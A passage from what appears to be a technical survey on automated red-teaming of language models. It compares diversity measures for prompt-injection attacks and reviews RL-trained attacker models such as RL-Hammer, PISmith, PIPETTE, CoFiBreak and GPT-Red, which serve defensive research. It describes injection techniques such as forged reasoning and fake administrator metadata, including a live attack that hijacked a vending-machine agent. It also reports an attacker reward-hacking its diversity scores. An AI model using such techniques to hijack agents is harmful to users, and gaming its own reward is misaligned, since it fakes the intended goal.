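
A technique counts once whether it appears in one success or in 500, so coverage can't distinguish a balanced set from one that relies almost entirely on a single technique. For this reason, Damianakis and Psounis also report the average Jaccard distance between the techniques of two attacks:

*J*(*i*, *j*) = 1 − |*T*ᵢ ∩ *T*ⱼ| / |*T*ᵢ ∪ *T*ⱼ|

This is the formula for wording distance with techniques in place of tokens. If one attack claims authority and adds urgency, and another adds urgency to a role-play, they share one technique out of three and are 0.67 apart. Attacks with few techniques tend to score as further apart, because short lists have less chance to overlap.

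An invented example shows how much the choice of measure matters. A tester has ten triggers that all claim to come from the user but are worded very differently. A colleague has four triggers, each using a different technique, that share most of their wording because they came from one template. Every trigger contains 20 distinct words. Any two of the tester's triggers share four words, and any two of the colleague's share 12.

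| | Ten rewordings of one technique | Four techniques in similar words |
|---|---|---|
| **Mean wording distance** | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| **Vendi score, by wording** | 9.6 | 3.2 |
| **Coverage of 34 techniques** | 1 (3%) | 4 (12%) |
| **Mean Jaccard distance, by technique** | 0 | 1 |
| **Vendi score, by technique** | 1 | 4 |

The ten rewordings are more diverse than the four triggers by wording, but less diverse by technique. They would still be more diverse by wording if there were only four of them, since any four have a Vendi score of 3.9. The four triggers are more informative for a developer who wants to know which weaknesses a model has, because a single defence might stop all ten rewordings.

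### PIATLAS as a yardstick

Measuring coverage requires a list of techniques. The most detailed list for prompt injection is PIATLAS, from Damianakis and Psounis's *SoK*. They began with a simplified account of how a model handles an instruction in its input. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, ranks it against other instructions, weighs the reasons to comply, considers the situation, and chooses a form of response. An attacker can interfere with each step by changing one part of the text while keeping the same payload, so PIATLAS has six classes of techniques, one for each step.

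| Class | What the attacker changes | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | the instruction itself | presenting the payload as a step in the user's task | 7 | 26 |
| Structural spoofing | its apparent source | faking a tool's output | 5 | 14 |
| Obfuscation | how legible it is | encoding or translating the text | 8 | 29 |
| Social engineering | the reason to comply | claiming authority | 7 | 32 |
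| Scenario framing | the situation | setting the request in a game | 4 | 13 |
| Output coercion | the form of the response | forbidding a refusal | 3 | 18 |

The totals are 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The published list has 131 sub-techniques, and Damianakis and Psounis added one for AUTOPI because none of them covered meaningless strings.

A classification used to measure diversity has to sort attacks by one property only. PIATLAS sorts them by how the attacker built the text, not by where they planted it, what they wanted or how they found it. Otherwise, the same trigger sent by email and placed on a web page would count as two techniques. The categories also must not overlap, so PIATLAS has rules for difficult cases. For example, a claim of authority in prose is social engineering, but the same claim made with a fake system tag is structural spoofing. Each technique must also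 be recognisable from the text alone.

The size of a collection is a poor measure of its diversity. The 2,000 templates from Agent Security Bench, a popular benchmark, draw on only two of the six classes in the list, whereas 20 templates from Greshake and colleagues draw on all six.

PIATLAS describes its six classes as a heuristic, not a proven division. It compares them with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes and finds none that requires a seventh class, but this comparison was not independent. PIATLAS also classifies optimised strings by their appearance, usually under a single technique, meaningless sequences. A thousand GCG suffixes could therefore count as one technique even if some of them worked on the model in different ways.

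Language models do most of the labelling, which is another source of error. On 300 attacks, the model's technique labels matched the first author's with an F1 score of 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement). For AUTOPI, a model labelled each attack in three separate calls, and a label counted if at least two calls agreed. About 89% of the sub-techniques assigned by a single call were correct when tested against one author's judgments on disputed labels. Coverage is unusually sensitive to such errors because one false label is enough to add a technique. The labelling model's safety filter also blocked some calls, which removed 10% of one attacker's successes from the count but hardly any of some other attackers' successes.

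Another problem is that coverage counts every technique in an attack, even if only one made it work. The median template in the benchmarks combines three techniques. To find out which ones mattered, a tester would have to remove them one at a time and rerun the attack.

A coverage score is circular if the attacker used the same list to generate its attacks. AUTOPI writes an attack for each sub-technique in PIATLAS, so its high coverage might only reflect how it works. To guard against this, Damianakis and Psounis didn't tell the labelling model which attacker had written a text or which technique it was meant to use. The model assigned the intended sub-technique to only 73% of the successes from AUTOPI's sweep of the list. They also reported embedding distances and Vendi scores, which don't depend on the list. These checks help, but the coverage score still ignores any variation that the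 list doesn't capture. Scoring with a different list is a stronger safeguard. Song and colleagues trained their attacker with one list of techniques and evaluated it with another.

### Comparing equal numbers of successes

An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a rare technique. Suppose attacker X succeeds 100 times, using one technique 91 times and nine others once each. Attacker Y succeeds ten times, using five techniques twice each. X covers ten techniques and Y covers five, but X is clearly more repetitive.

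The solution is to ask how many techniques each would show in the same number of successes. If an attacker has *S* successes, of which *s*ⱼ use technique *j*, the expected number of techniques in a random sample of *k* is

Σⱼ [ 1 − C(*S* − *s*ⱼ, *k*) / C(*S*, *k*) ]

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. In ten successes, X would show its main technique and, on average, 0.9 of the others, a total of 1.9 compared with Y's five. Ecologists use the same correction, called rarefaction, to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes. Damianakis and Psounis set *k* to the number of successes of the least successful attacker, and average over up to 5,000 random samples. They treat the Vendi score in the same way.

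The correction works poorly when *k* is small, because it then favours attackers that combine techniques. Eight attacks with one technique each can cover at most eight techniques, while eight attacks with five each could cover all 34. By design, the correction also gives no credit for succeeding more often, so ASR has to be reported separately.

### Diversity and predictability

The diversity of a set of triggers is how much they differ from one another. How easily a defender can spot them depends instead on how they compare with ordinary text and known attacks.

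Perplexity, which Li and colleagues used to compare their readable prompts with GCG's strings, covers the comparison with ordinary text. For a trigger of *N* tokens *w*₁ to *w*_*N*,

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁ … *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/100, the perplexity is 100. GCG strings have far higher perplexity, so a filter that rejects very high perplexity would catch most of them, even in a set whose strings have almost no tokens in common.

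A trigger with low perplexity can still be easy to anticipate. The ten rewordings in the example above might all read like normal English, but a defender who knows the technique could prepare for them. How easy a trigger is to anticipate depends on its distance from the nearest known attack, and even a diverse set can contain only predictable triggers. For example, a set with one successful attack for each technique in PIATLAS would have full coverage but contain nothing new.

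Coverage would also miss a technique that isn't on the list. PIATLAS assigns any injection that fits no other class to instruction manipulation, so a new kind of attack would probably count as a plain command. PIATLAS allows new classes, but one condition is that the new kind of attack has already appeared in at least three independent public sources or incidents.

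## Rewarding a trained attacker for diversity

A measure of diversity can also serve as a training target. A tester can train a language model to generate as many injections as needed, instead of searching for one trigger at a time. How much the injections differ depends on what the training rewards, and the simplest choice is to reward only success.

### Group-relative reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to do whatever scored well. To train an attacker, a program repeats four steps:

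1. It gives the attacker model a payload, such as an instruction to unlock the user's front door, and the attacker writes a group of injections for it.
2. It plants each injection in data that the target model reads.
3. It gives an injection a reward of 1 if the target carries out the payload, and 0 otherwise.
4. It adjusts the attacker's parameters so that injections with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

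The program needs only the target's responses, so it can train an attacker against a closed model. All the attackers in this section use versions of one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *r* is the injection's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The injection's advantage, *A*, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that injection.

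Suppose six of eight injections succeed. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +0.58 and each failure −1.73. A success gets +0.58 whether it uses a technique the attacker has tried many times or a new one.

Now suppose that five of the eight injections used technique A and all succeeded, while three used technique B and only one succeeded. The advantages for A add up to +2.9, and those for B to −2.9. The training therefore makes B rarer, even though B works a third of the time and may exploit a different weakness. The attacker then has fewer chances to improve B. If this continues, the attacker will write only A, which is an example of mode collapse. Once all eight injections in a group succeed, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the training does not bring B back.

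### How much diversity training removes

Tava measured this loss in jailbreaks. He trained a 14-billion-parameter attacker in three runs and rewarded it only for success. During each run he also trained the target, a smaller model, to refuse the attacks that had worked. After 24 updates, the attackers retained 63%, 61% and 63% of their initial variety, measured by embedding distance between attacks for the same request. Their first-attempt success rate against the original target rose from 0–4% to 58–85%.

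In two runs, variety first increased, in one case to 1.66 times its initial value, and then fell as the attacker became more successful. The correlation between variety and success ranged from −0.84 to −0.91, but both changed steadily with training time, so the correlation doesn't show that one caused the other.

The techniques changed as well. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical made up 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Requests to put the content in another format, such as a list or a translation, fell from 53% to 16%. But the runs ended with different mixes of techniques. Fictional or hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successes in one run and 32% in another, where three other techniques accounted for 17–30% each. These two runs scored almost the same on the embedding measure, which is another sign that it captures technique poorly.

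Part of the measured loss comes from the attacks growing longer. Among attacks of similar length, retention was 68–72%. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the final figures look somewhat more certain than they are. He did not run a version with a fixed target, so the effect of training both models together is unknown. He also did not test whether the attacks worked on other models.

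### RL-Hammer

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied GRPO to prompt injection in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Their system, RL-Hammer, trains an 8-billion-parameter attacker on a benchmark of agents that use tools. An injection succeeds only if the agent takes the intended action with the right details. Plain GRPO reached about 60% success on the undefended Llama-3.1-8B but stayed near zero on models with defences. When every injection in a group fails, all the advantages are zero, so the attacker learns nothing.

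Their main solution was to attack an easy model and a robust one at the same time, with partial reward for an injection that works on only one. The attacker can then learn from its early successes on the easy model. They also removed GRPO's standard penalty for moving away from the attacker's original behaviour. Removing it made learning faster, but the penalty may also have helped keep the output varied.

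Wen and colleagues tested each attacker on models it had not trained against. In this table, every attacker except the first had Llama-3.1-8B as its easy target, and the attacker for GPT-5 also trained on GPT-5-mini. Each figure is the success rate on 100 test cases.

| Source model | On the source | On GPT-4o | On GPT-5 | On Gemini 2.5 Flash | On Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 13% |
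| GPT-4o | 98% | – | 1% | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 72% | 63% | – | 18% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 63% | 0% | – | 10% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 77% | 26% | 0% | 24% | – |

These attackers transferred far better than the GCG triggers in Hofer and colleagues' tests, which almost never worked outside the source model's family. The results partly fit the pattern that attacks on resistant models transfer best. The attacker for GPT-5 succeeded 63% of the time on GPT-4o, while the attacker for GPT-4o succeeded only 1% of the time on GPT-5. But on Gemini and Claude, the attacker for GPT-4o did better than the one for GPT-5, so resistance is not the only factor.

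The attacks were much less varied than one might expect from a language model. An attacker often settled on one template. In one run it surrounded the payload with polite thanks, and in another it firmly ordered the agent to change tasks. Wen and colleagues point out that a tester could discard such an attacker and reuse its template. In effect, the training had produced a single trigger that worked for many payloads. Separate runs produced different techniques, so a tester could build a more varied set by repeating the training, though each repetition would require a full training run.

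The researchers then tried to make a single attacker's attacks more diverse by adding four diversity rewards, some based on wording and others on meaning. The diversity scores rose, but often because the attacker changed the case of letters or put irrelevant text in front of the same attack. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Both tricks exploit weaknesses in the measures, because changing the case produces different tokens and adding irrelevant text moves the embedding of the whole injection. Since the attack techniques stayed much the same, the experiment can't show how much real diversity would have reduced the attacker's success.

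### Learning from rare successes

In *PISmith* (2026), Yin, Geng and colleagues handled rare successes differently. They trained their attacker only on the defended model, and found that plain GRPO then fails in two ways. The attacker copies the details of the few injections that worked, so its output becomes repetitive before it finds a generally effective approach. Failures also greatly outnumber successes, so they dominate each update even though they give little information about what would work.

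To prevent repetition, PISmith rewards entropy, which measures how evenly the attacker spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is zero if the attacker always chooses the same token. PISmith rewards entropy only when it falls below a set level, because a constant reward would turn the injections into nonsense. The reward is largest when few injections succeed.

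To make better use of rare successes, PISmith multiplies their advantages by

*γ* = 1 + (*γ*ₘₐₓ − 1) · (*τ* − *μ*) / *τ*

where *μ* is the share of injections that succeed and *τ* is a threshold. The multiplier is close to its maximum when almost nothing works and falls to 1 when *μ* reaches *τ*.

Yin and colleagues trained the attacker on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 datasets. The target was Meta-SecAlign-8B, an injection-resistant model.

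| Training method | Average success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 5% |
| RL-Hammer | 48% |
| PISmith without the entropy reward | 9% |
| PISmith without the multiplier | 57% |
| PISmith | 87% |

Here, rewarding variety greatly increased success. When successes are rare, an attacker has to try many things to find one that works, so variety and success don't compete. They may start to compete once the attacker has found a reliable technique, which is when PISmith reduces its entropy reward. Entropy measures only the choice of tokens, so an attacker can have high entropy by wording the same technique in many ways.

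The main experiments test PISmith on new tasks but not on new models. Training on more varied tasks made its attacks more successful. Adding agent tasks from a second benchmark to the training data raised the per-attempt success rate against GPT-5-nano on the original benchmark from 24% to 52%.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr address the same shortage of successes in *Learning to Inject* (2026). Their system, AutoInject, uses a learned reward that scores injections by comparison, so two failed injections can receive different scores and the attacker can learn before its first success. AutoInject also aims to leave the user's task working, so that the user is less likely to notice the attack. Its attacker, with only 1.5 billion parameters, succeeded 21.9% of the time on Meta-SecAlign-70B, where handwritten templates failed completely. Chen and colleagues report that many of the injections also worked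 on other models and tasks. Diversity is not one of the system's stated aims, so these results provide little evidence about the trade-off between diversity and success.

### Whether a stronger attacker gives better training data

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared RL-Hammer with PISmith to test whether adversarial training should use injections from the attacker that succeeds most often.

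They ran both attackers against two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 560 training tasks, and kept every successful injection. They then trained each model on these injections in one of two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to take the same actions with an injection present as it had taken without one. In reinforcement learning, it was rewarded for completing the user's task without carrying out the payload.

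Finally, they tested the trained models on 40 cases from a different benchmark, using three attacks that were not in the training data. One attack imitates the markers that separate speakers in a chat. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, repeatedly revise an injection based on the results, for up to about 250 attempts per case. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack did best, and the results for PIPETTE, the researchers' own attacker.

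| Model and attacker | Training tasks broken | Successful injections | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 70.54% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RL-Hammer | 25.18% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, PISmith | 27.32% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
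| Llama-3.1-8B, PIPETTE | 41.07% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke twice as many training tasks as RL-Hammer. But attacks hijacked the model trained on PISmith's injections with reinforcement learning in 47.5% of cases, compared with 27.5% for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. PISmith's data also gave worse results in both Llama comparisons, but slightly better results after supervised training on Qwen3-4B.

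The test set is too small to rank the two attackers. Each case is worth 2.5 percentage points. Even the largest difference, 19 cases against 11, could be chance, and the other three are only one or two cases. Still, PISmith's much higher success in training brought no clear benefit to the defender in these results.

The 40 cases are also unusually hard for the defender, because He et al. chose them from cases in which a simpler attack had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general.

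### PIPETTE's reward for unexplained successes

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith's extra successes came from using the same few techniques on more tasks. They designed PIPETTE to reward a success more if techniques it has already found do not explain it. It does this in several steps:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it overrides the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
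2. An embedding model turns each description into a vector.
3. An algorithm finds a small set of basic techniques, called primitives, from which it can approximately rebuild all the descriptions.
4. For each new success, the program finds the primitives that best match its description, and a second language model rates how completely they explain the injection.

The third step, called dictionary learning, minimises

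½ ‖*X* − *DΓ*‖² + *α* ‖*Γ*‖₁

where *X* holds the vectors of the descriptions, *D* holds the primitives, and *Γ* records how much of each primitive goes into each description. The first part is the error in rebuilding the descriptions. The second penalises the use of many primitives at once, so each description ends up as a combination of a few. One primitive that PIPETTE found was to pretend that the current task is complete and then start a new one. Another was to present the payload as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

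The rating in the fourth step becomes an explainability score, *ES*, between 0 and 1. The reward for coverage is

*r* = success × (1 − *ES*)

where success is 1 or 0. A failed injection gets nothing, however original it is, so the attacker can't raise its reward by writing nonsense. The tricks that defeated RL-Hammer's diversity rewards should also fail, because the program compares descriptions of how an injection works, not the injection's own wording.

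PIPETTE calculates a separate advantage for success and for coverage and then adds them, with a weight for each. Suppose again that six of eight injections succeed. Five of them repeat a known technique and have an *ES* of 0.9, and the sixth uses a new technique and has an *ES* of 0.2. If coverage counts half as much as success, the advantages change as follows:

| Injection | Success only | Success and coverage |
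|---|---|---|
| Each of the five repeats | +0.58 | +0.45 |
| The new technique | +0.58 | +1.88 |
| Each of the two failures | −1.73 | −2.06 |

Training now reinforces the new technique about four times as strongly as a repeat. Repeats still have a positive advantage, so training doesn't push the attacker to abandon a technique that works.

The program rebuilds the set of primitives at regular intervals. If the set were fixed, the attacker could find one technique missing from it and repeat that technique indefinitely. The program also keeps the earlier descriptions, so the attacker can't collect the reward again by returning to an old technique.

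### PIPETTE's results

PIPETTE broke more training tasks than either other attacker on both models, so its diversity reward did not visibly reduce its success. Models trained on its injections were also the most robust in all four comparisons. Across the four, the best attack hijacked them in 15 of 160 tests, compared with 33 for models trained on RL-Hammer's data and 43 for those trained on PISmith's. The tests used the same 40 cases four times, so they provide less information than 160 separate cases would.

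It is less certain that the diversity reward caused the improvement. PIPETTE trained on 12 tasks at each step and generated six injections for each, while the other attackers trained on four tasks and generated 16 or 32 for each. Over 250 steps, PIPETTE trained on a task 3,000 times and the others 1,000 times. This difference alone could have helped PIPETTE break more tasks and collect more varied injections. He and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets differ in size and sampling. The most informative control would be PIPETTE without the coverage reward, but their ablation tests, which remove one component at a time, cover only the defender's training.

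They also checked whether the techniques each attacker had found could explain the chat-imitation attacks used in the evaluation. On Qwen3-4B, the average explainability score reached about 0.60 for PIPETTE and levelled off near 0.20 for RL-Hammer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were about 0.77 and 0.35. PISmith's score stopped improving early in training. These results support the claim that the two older attackers kept returning to known techniques, but the check tests coverage of only one kind of attack. The score also depends on a language model's ratings, which the researchers did not compare with human judgments.

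He and colleagues did not test whether the injections transferred to other models. Each attacker began as a copy of the model it attacked, and the researchers used its injections to train only that model.

The complete PIPETTE system also trains the defender in a new way. The model learns to inspect each tool's output for instructions and to check that each planned action serves the user's request. Training also scores individual tokens by comparing how likely they are when the model is told to ignore the injection with how likely they are when it is told to obey. With both parts, the genetic search's success rate on the 40 cases fell from 92.5% to 10% on gpt-oss-20b and from 70% to 5% on Qwen3.6-27B.

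Supervised training, which had produced the lowest hijacking rates in the comparison above, made the models worse at ordinary tasks, but the new training did not. Without any attack, the undefended Qwen3-4B completed 61.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 58.8% after supervised training on PIPETTE's injections and 65.0% with the complete system. On Llama-3.1-8B, the completion rate was 40.2% without a defense, 29.9% after supervised training and 41.2% with the complete system. These gains come from the defender's training, since the injections were the same.

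### A diversity reward that sometimes stopped learning

Two other studies rewarded diversity in attacks that arrive as the user's own request, which are closer to jailbreaks than to injections. The first, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026), trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for any goal described in ordinary language, such as producing malware. Some variety comes from the attacker's instructions, which include a specific example of the goal and suggest a way to disguise it.

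Their best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the kinds of goal used in training, compared with 34% for the untrained model. It succeeded 29% of the time on new kinds of goal, compared with 21% for the untrained model. Without a diversity reward, training made the successful attacks slightly less varied on average. However, the more successful trained attackers also tended to produce more varied attacks.

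The researchers then added a reward for attacks whose embeddings differed from those of a fixed collection written by the untrained model. In one configuration, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals but more often on new ones, and its successful attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. When they added the same reward to their best configuration, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded. They ran each configuration only once and gave success and diversity equal weight, so a different weight might have prevented the collapse.

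A fixed collection also lets an attacker move away from the old attacks once and then repeat itself, a problem that PIPETTE's regular updates are meant to avoid. The attacker did not do this in the successful run, where its attacks also became less similar to one another.

Padmakumar and colleagues tested each attacker on Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, at least one of which was held out from that attacker's training. The attackers had some success on held-out models, but the overall averages do not show how much worse they did there than on the model they trained on.

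### CoFiBreak

Song and colleagues provide the best evidence on the trade-offs of diversity and on whether diverse attacks transfer. Their attacker, CoFiBreak, writes jailbreaks that span several messages. It receives a diversity reward only if another language model judges the attack effective enough.

Part of the reward is for technique. The program labels the techniques in each message from a list of seven and calculates each technique's share of use within the group. An attack that uses a single technique *k* gets a reward of

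*r* = −log *p̄*ₖ

where *p̄*ₖ is that technique's share among the effective attacks. If one technique makes up 80% of use and another 20%, an attack that uses only the common one gets 0.22, and an attack that uses only the rare one gets 1.61. A second part of the reward is for differences in content. It measures how far an attack's embedding, with the request removed, lies from the nearest attack in the group and from attacks earlier in training. An attacker that switched techniques but kept the same characters and setting would therefore lose some of its reward.

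The most useful comparison is with SEMA, an earlier attacker with the same base model, training requests and kind of reward for success, but no reward for diversity. Song and colleagues tested both on 159 requests from a benchmark they had not used in training, then replayed the attacks unchanged on four held-out models. Each pair of figures gives success with one attempt and with ten.

| Model | SEMA | CoFiBreak |
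|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (source) | 70.6% / 98.1% | 68.6% / 98.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 79.8% / 98.7% | 69.8% / 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.8% / 87.4% | 45.3% / 89.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% / 23.3% | 10.7% / 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.3% / 24.5% | 13.2% / 52.8% |

CoFiBreak's diversity score was 0.36, compared with 0.20 for SEMA. On the three more vulnerable models, CoFiBreak succeeded slightly less often than SEMA per attempt but at least as often within ten attempts. On the two resistant models, it did better on both measures. A varied attacker may have an advantage on a resistant model because the technique that worked best on the source model often fails there. But on a second benchmark, where most requests had appeared in training, SEMA's success rate within ten attempts on GPT-5-mini was 26.9%, compared with 20.0% for CoFiBreak.

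CoFiBreak also used 1.6 to 2 times as many techniques as SEMA, for equal numbers of successful attacks, on the three held-out models where the researchers counted them. They counted using a separate evaluation list of 397 techniques.

In smaller tests on 30 requests and the source model, attacks succeeded less often when the diversity reward was applied more broadly or given more weight. When the researchers also rewarded ineffective attacks for diversity, the diversity score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but success per attempt fell from 67% to 41%. With a low reward weight, at least one of five attempts succeeded on every request. With the weight used in the main experiments, at least one succeeded on 93% of requests, a difference of only two requests, and with about twice that weight, on 73%.

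Song and colleagues therefore found attacks that were effective, diverse and, to some degree, transferable, with little loss in success. But a jailbreak over several messages can build gradually on the model's replies, while an injection planted in a web page usually has to work in a single message. This rules out, for injections, some of the techniques that made these attacks diverse.

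## Training one attacker against many models

A diversity reward keeps an attacker varied by changing the reward for each success. Training the attacker against many models is another way to keep it varied, and it leaves the reward unchanged. One reliable technique is enough to succeed against a single model but may not be enough against many models with different weaknesses.

OpenAI tried this on a large scale with GPT-Red, a language model trained to find prompt injections and jailbreaks. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that training started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent commercial models. Two of these researchers also worked on the 2019 study of universal triggers. According to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement, also titled *GPT-Red*, the company keeps the model internal so that real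 attackers can't use it.

### How GPT-Red and its defenders train

GPT-Red learns by self-play, which means that the attacker and its defenders train at the same time. Each round has five steps:

1. The program picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as sending a private key to an outside server.
2. The defender starts the task, and the program pauses it when it is about to read outside material, such as an email or a search result.
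3. GPT-Red writes an injection for that place. It can first test drafts on the defender.
4. The program inserts the final version, and the defender carries on.
5. GPT-Red earns a reward if the injection achieves the goal within the rules. The defender earns one for resisting the injection and completing the user's task. The program then updates both models.

The defender has to complete the task because a model that ignored all outside text would resist every injection but be useless as an agent.

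The rules let GPT-Red alter one tool response or a few ordinary files, but not privileged files such as a user's standing instructions to a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is about to alter. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and rejected attacks receive no reward.

After a test, GPT-Red sometimes receives a record of everything the defender did, and often receives the probabilities of the defender's tokens. Wallace and colleagues describe this as black-box access, but an outsider attacking a commercial product would usually get less information.

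Testing drafts makes a large difference. In an experiment with an untrained attacker, revising one attack over a series of queries worked better than using the same number of queries for independent attempts. GPT-Red also learned to write small programs that try many variants of an attack at once.

During self-play, the attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a technique and recovered when the attacker found another. The attacker started with simple orders to ignore earlier instructions. Later it used forged reasoning, which Ye and colleagues discovered independently.

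### One defender or many

In preliminary experiments with only one defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested whether a learning defender prevents such a collapse. His earlier study of jailbreaks had always trained both the attacker and the defender, so he added a run in which the defender never changed. After 12 updates, the attacker retained 89% of its initial variety against the learning defender and 50% against the fixed one. After 24 updates, the figures were 55% and 52%, so the learning defender had delayed the loss but not prevented it.

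Each condition ran once, and the two runs already differed before the defender's first update, so the length of the delay is uncertain. The reward seems to be the cause. In both runs, attacks that resembled earlier successes were 10–14 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks, so an attacker rewarded only for success increasingly produced such attacks. By the end, more than 80% of the attacks in a typical batch began with the same four words.

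OpenAI's solution was to train against many defenders, especially ones robust to different types of attack. Wallace and colleagues found that this encouraged attacks on each defender's particular weaknesses. To demonstrate this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders. When they replayed the attacks it had found against each defender on the other eight, the attacks did not reliably transfer.

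An invented example shows why training of this kind can increase diversity and reduce transfer together. Suppose that four techniques have these success rates on three defenders:

| Technique | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 33% |
| D | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An attacker that trains only on defender 1 learns A. An attacker that trains on all three defenders, and can test drafts to find out what each is vulnerable to, learns to use A on defender 1, B on defender 2 and C on defender 3. It succeeds 80% of the time, even though each technique usually fails on the other two defenders. Only D would succeed at least 50% of the time on every defender, but this attacker has no reason to use it.

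An attacker that can't tell the defenders apart should always use D. If *s*(*a*, *m*) is the success rate of technique *a* on defender *m*, and there are *M* defenders, the best average success rates are

with tailoring: (1/*M*) Σₘ maxₐ *s*(*a*, *m*)

without tailoring: maxₐ (1/*M*) Σₘ *s*(*a*, *m*)

An attacker that can choose the best technique for each defender succeeds at least as often as one that must use the same technique on all of them. In this example, the rates are 80% and 50%. Using one technique on every defender resembles searching for a prompt that minimizes the summed losses across models. Adding defenders therefore makes an attacker more diverse only if it can adapt to each one and no single technique works best on all of them. If technique D succeeded 85% of the time against every defender, even an attacker that could adapt would use only D.

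The nine-defender experiment is stronger evidence of tailoring than of diversity. An attack that works on one model may fail on another because the second model is harder to break, or because the wording suits the first model's quirks. Neither explanation requires the attacker to have used a different technique for each defender.

Wallace and colleagues judged the diversity of the finished GPT-Red's attacks by reading them. They report strong variety between attempts, even on the same task, and say that examples or general guidance can steer the attacker towards a chosen strategy. Of the eight randomly chosen injections they print, at least three imitate the model's own reasoning. Others imitate software messages, such as a notice that a project has failed a required check. Eight examples are too few to show how often GPT-Red repeats itself, and no published measure of coverage or distance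 allows a comparison with PIPETTE or CoFiBreak.

OpenAI's test sets also suggest that individual training runs still tend to produce specialised attackers. Three of the direct-injection sets come from earlier attackers that each concentrated on one kind of attack: forged reasoning, fake system messages, or short prompts that exploit ambiguous rules.

### Transfer of an attack and transfer of an attacker

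If GPT-Red tailors its attacks, replaying them on other models underestimates how useful it is to a tester. Transfer, as defined at the start, means that an unchanged trigger works on a held-out model. An attacker can also transfer, by writing new attacks that work on models or tasks absent from its training.

The best evidence that GPT-Red transfers in this sense comes from scenarios that differ from its training tasks, taken from the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. GPT-5.5, without special training, did about as well as the humans when it couldn't test its attacks, and much better when it could. GPT-Red beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of test queries, so its lead did not come only from testing. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find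 kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

Two further tests used new settings:

- GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten held-out scenarios, with the goal of stealing data. It used an unfamiliar set-up in which it could choose the order of the scenarios and apply lessons from one to the next. On the easier scenarios it progressed about as fast as GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 then stalled and GPT-Red continued to find attacks.
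- GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It developed its attack in a simulation, then used it on the live agent with fake metadata that made the message appear to come from a trusted administrator. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order another to sell at that price, and cancelled a customer's order.

The vending machine is a single case, but it shows that an attack can transfer from a simulation to a real system. The two tests with comparison figures used OpenAI's own models, which are related to those GPT-Red had trained against. These tests are good evidence that the attacker transfers to new tasks, but they don't show how well it would do against another developer's models.

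Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on held-out GPT versions, including models up to GPT-5.2. The attacks succeeded much more often on earlier GPT-5 models, in some cases nearly twice as often. Because the attacks were unchanged, this shows that they transfer but doesn't show whether the attacker itself would. The result agrees with the competition's finding that attacks on robust models also tend to work on weaker ones. The nine-defender result may look different because the defenders' strengths vary by type of attack, so they can't be ranked simply from weak to strong.

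### GPT-5.6 after training on GPT-Red's attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's injections in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a family of three models (Sol, Terra and Luna). To test GPT-5.6, the researchers held back the stronger half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and trained on the weaker half. They also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and all the agentic coding datasets. On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

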